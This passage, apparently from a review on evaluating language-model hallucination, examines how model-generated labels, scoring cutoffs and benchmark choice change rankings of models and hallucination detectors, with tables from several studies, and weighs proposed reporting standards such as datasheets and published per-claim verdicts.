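Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels in TRIVIA+ with labels from a language model, which were right 74.9% of the time. The F1 score of a language-model judge given a few worked examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, while a specially trained detector's score rose only from 0.663 to 0.708. The judge probably gained more because it tends to make the same mistakes as the model that supplied the labels. An evaluator using the model's labels would conclude that the judge was far better than the detector, although the human labels show a small difference.

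Human labels also contain errors. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six judgments on each sentence.

### Whether rankings survive

Different studies may rank models in a similar order even if their hallucination rates aren't comparable. OpenFActScore and the two older versions of FActScore gave GPT-4 very different scores but ranked ten models almost identically, and TriQua's scores correlated closely with human scores despite differing from them by several points. Someone choosing between models might therefore be able to rely on any reasonable evaluation.

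The direction of an effect can also stay the same when the metric changes. Kulkarni and colleagues compared models before and after training to follow instructions, using nine metrics on two datasets. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 18 tests, and they conclude that this training reduces hallucination. Significance alone doesn't show that all 16 differences were in the same direction, but Critic and GPT-4, which they consider the more reliable metrics, support the conclusion.

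Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tests rankings more directly. Ten models produced 69,557 academic citations. A program searched three databases for each citation and scored how well its title, authors and year matched a real publication, from 0 to 100. The main analysis counts any citation scoring below 80 as hallucinated. A second analysis lowers the cutoff to 65, so more imperfect matches count as real.

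The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.758, where 1 would mean the order had not changed. The table shows seven of the ten models, and rank 1 is the lowest hallucination rate.

| Model | Rate, cutoff 80 | Rank | Rate, cutoff 65 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 1 | 9.3% | 1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 2 | 17.8% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 3 | 14.0% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 4 | 11.8% | 2 |
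| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 6 | 23.8% | 10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 9 | 18.0% | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 10 | 22.8% | 9 |

In Naser's published table, switching from the strict cutoff to the lenient one moves GPT-5-nano from second to fifth, and Llama 4 Maverick takes its place. This contradicts Naser's statement that the top three models stay the same, and Naser also concludes that the main findings do not depend on the cutoff. The switch reverses the order of 10 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models. Some of these reversals are large. GPT-5-nano's rate is 10 percentage points lower than Maverick's with the strict cutoff and 6 points higher with the lenient one.

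The order changes because the models make different kinds of mistakes. About 22% of Maverick's citations scored between 65 and 79, compared with 5% of GPT-5-nano's, so Maverick gains much more from the lower cutoff. Kimi K2.5 drops to last place because the four models that had ranked below it gained more, with 30% to 34% of their citations in this range compared with 23% of Kimi's. Naser attributes the drop to an unusually large share of Kimi's citations in this range, but the published counts suggest the opposite.

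Neither cutoff is clearly right. A model with web search checked 75 citations that scored between 65 and 79 and judged 71 of them to be real works. The strict rule therefore counts many citations of real works as hallucinations, although these citations may give the wrong title, authors or year. An evaluator has to decide whether to treat such a citation as invented or merely inaccurate, and the ranking depends on that decision.

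Model rankings are least secure when two scoring rules differ in how they treat something that one model does much more often than another, such as garbling a title or declining to answer. Scores from the two rules can correlate highly across many models, mostly because of large gaps between strong and weak ones, even if the rules put the two models a reader is choosing between in opposite orders.

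Changing the test material can alter a ranking even more. The next table gives the F1 scores and ranks (in parentheses) of six detectors from the study by Chen and colleagues. SelfCheckGPT checks whether a model's answers are consistent across attempts. The others are the specially trained detector and language-model judges given three kinds of prompt.

| Detector | HaluEval | *RAGTruth* | TRIVIA+ |
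|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 0.996 (1) | 0.671 (1) | 0.663 (5) |
| SelfCheckGPT with a GPT-4 model | 0.870 (2) | 0.342 (6) | 0.614 (6) |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 (3) | 0.346 (5) | 0.675 (3) |
| Judge with an optimized prompt | 0.843 (4) | 0.538 (4) | 0.670 (4) |
| Judge with a few examples | 0.828 (5) | 0.628 (2) | 0.692 (2) |
| Judge with a plain prompt | 0.825 (6) | 0.617 (3) | 0.694 (1) |

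The plain judge ranks last on HaluEval and first on TRIVIA+. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.89, so the order of the methods almost completely reverses. The top five scores on TRIVIA+ are within about 0.03 of one another, so their exact order could be due to chance. But the first version of SelfCheckGPT falls from second place to last by a clear margin, and the gaps on RAGTruth are too large to dismiss as chance.

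Within TRIVIA+, the ranking also varies with source length. The trained detector scored slightly higher than the plain judge on sources shorter than 1,000 characters (0.725 against 0.712), but much lower on sources longer than 5,000 characters (0.504 against 0.621). A benchmark's mix of short and long documents could therefore determine which one scores higher overall.

Rankings are also of little use to someone who needs the hallucination rate itself. A hospital, for example, can't tell from a model's rank of second out of ten whether its summaries are accurate enough to use.

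### What the proposed remedies would fix

Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that researchers use an existing definition where possible and specify what they check outputs against, whether unverifiable statements count as hallucinations or only contradicted ones, and how many types of error they distinguish. Under the framework by Liu and colleagues, researchers would also specify a policy for conflicts between sources. Readers would then know what each study checked outputs against and could see when two studies measure different things.

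Papers also need to give the size of the unit and the total by which the errors are divided, because a rate can't be interpreted without them. Schmidtová and colleagues call the third item "granularity", but they mean the number of error categories, whereas Belikova and Rykov use the word for the size of the unit. A researcher could therefore follow the first recommendation completely without saying whether the rate is a share of claims or of responses.

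A second proposal, from Kim and colleagues, is to report confabulations, semantic illusions and expressed uncertainty separately, so that researchers can see which of them a new method improves. Readers who disagree about what counts as a hallucination could then add up only the types they consider relevant, much as they can use FaithBench's separate labels to calculate three different rates.

Comparing results by error category works less well between studies, because categories with similar names don't contain the same errors. Belikova and Rykov match categories across several datasets and find only approximate equivalents. For example, they pair "baseless information" in RAGTruth with "unsupported" in FActScore, but FActScore's category also includes contradicted facts, which RAGTruth labels separately. Researchers can't apply the types that Kim and colleagues propose to older results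 without running the models again, because labeling them requires asking each question in several ways.

Qi and colleagues call for unified annotation schemes, which would solve the problem of mismatched labels. But a single scheme would need a rule for whether true information that is missing from the source counts as an error, and that depends on the task. A detailed scheme that labels such information separately and lets readers decide whether to count it as an error would be more widely useful, though harder for annotators to apply.

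Standard datasheets address missing information more broadly. The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is a form on which researchers record how they ran a human evaluation, but only one of the 64 evaluations in the survey by Schmidtová and colleagues used it. Making a form compulsory may not be enough. Major language-processing conferences adopted the Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022, but of 47 papers that should have followed it, 14 didn't provide the annotators' instructions and 30 gave no details of the interface. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest a simpler checklist and stricter peer review.

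HEDS also covers only human evaluations, which a shrinking share of hallucination papers use. The number of hallucination papers using language models as judges rose from one in 2023 to 40 in 2024, according to the same survey. A datasheet for evaluations that use model judges would need to include the judge's exact version, its instructions and how often its judgments match human ones.

Schmidtová and colleagues also urge researchers to report agreement between annotators and ask reviewers not to reject papers just because agreement is low. Agreement figures would help readers judge whether a small difference between two models is meaningful. They would not show whether annotators disagreed because of careless work, unclear instructions or a question with no settled answer.

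Publishing model outputs and the individual verdicts on them would probably help comparison most, but only 20 of the surveyed papers released any annotation data. Belikova and Rykov point out that detailed verdicts can usually be combined into broader ones, but a single verdict on a response can't be divided into verdicts on its parts. Chen and colleagues plan to release their sentence labels so that others can combine them differently.

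If an evaluator published the verdict on every claim about the Orrin Street Bridge, a reader could calculate the claim rate or the response rate, with or without the unsupported claims. If the evaluator also published the text, the reader could check the claims against another reference. But the reader could compare the model with one from another study only if both models had answered the same questions under the same conditions.
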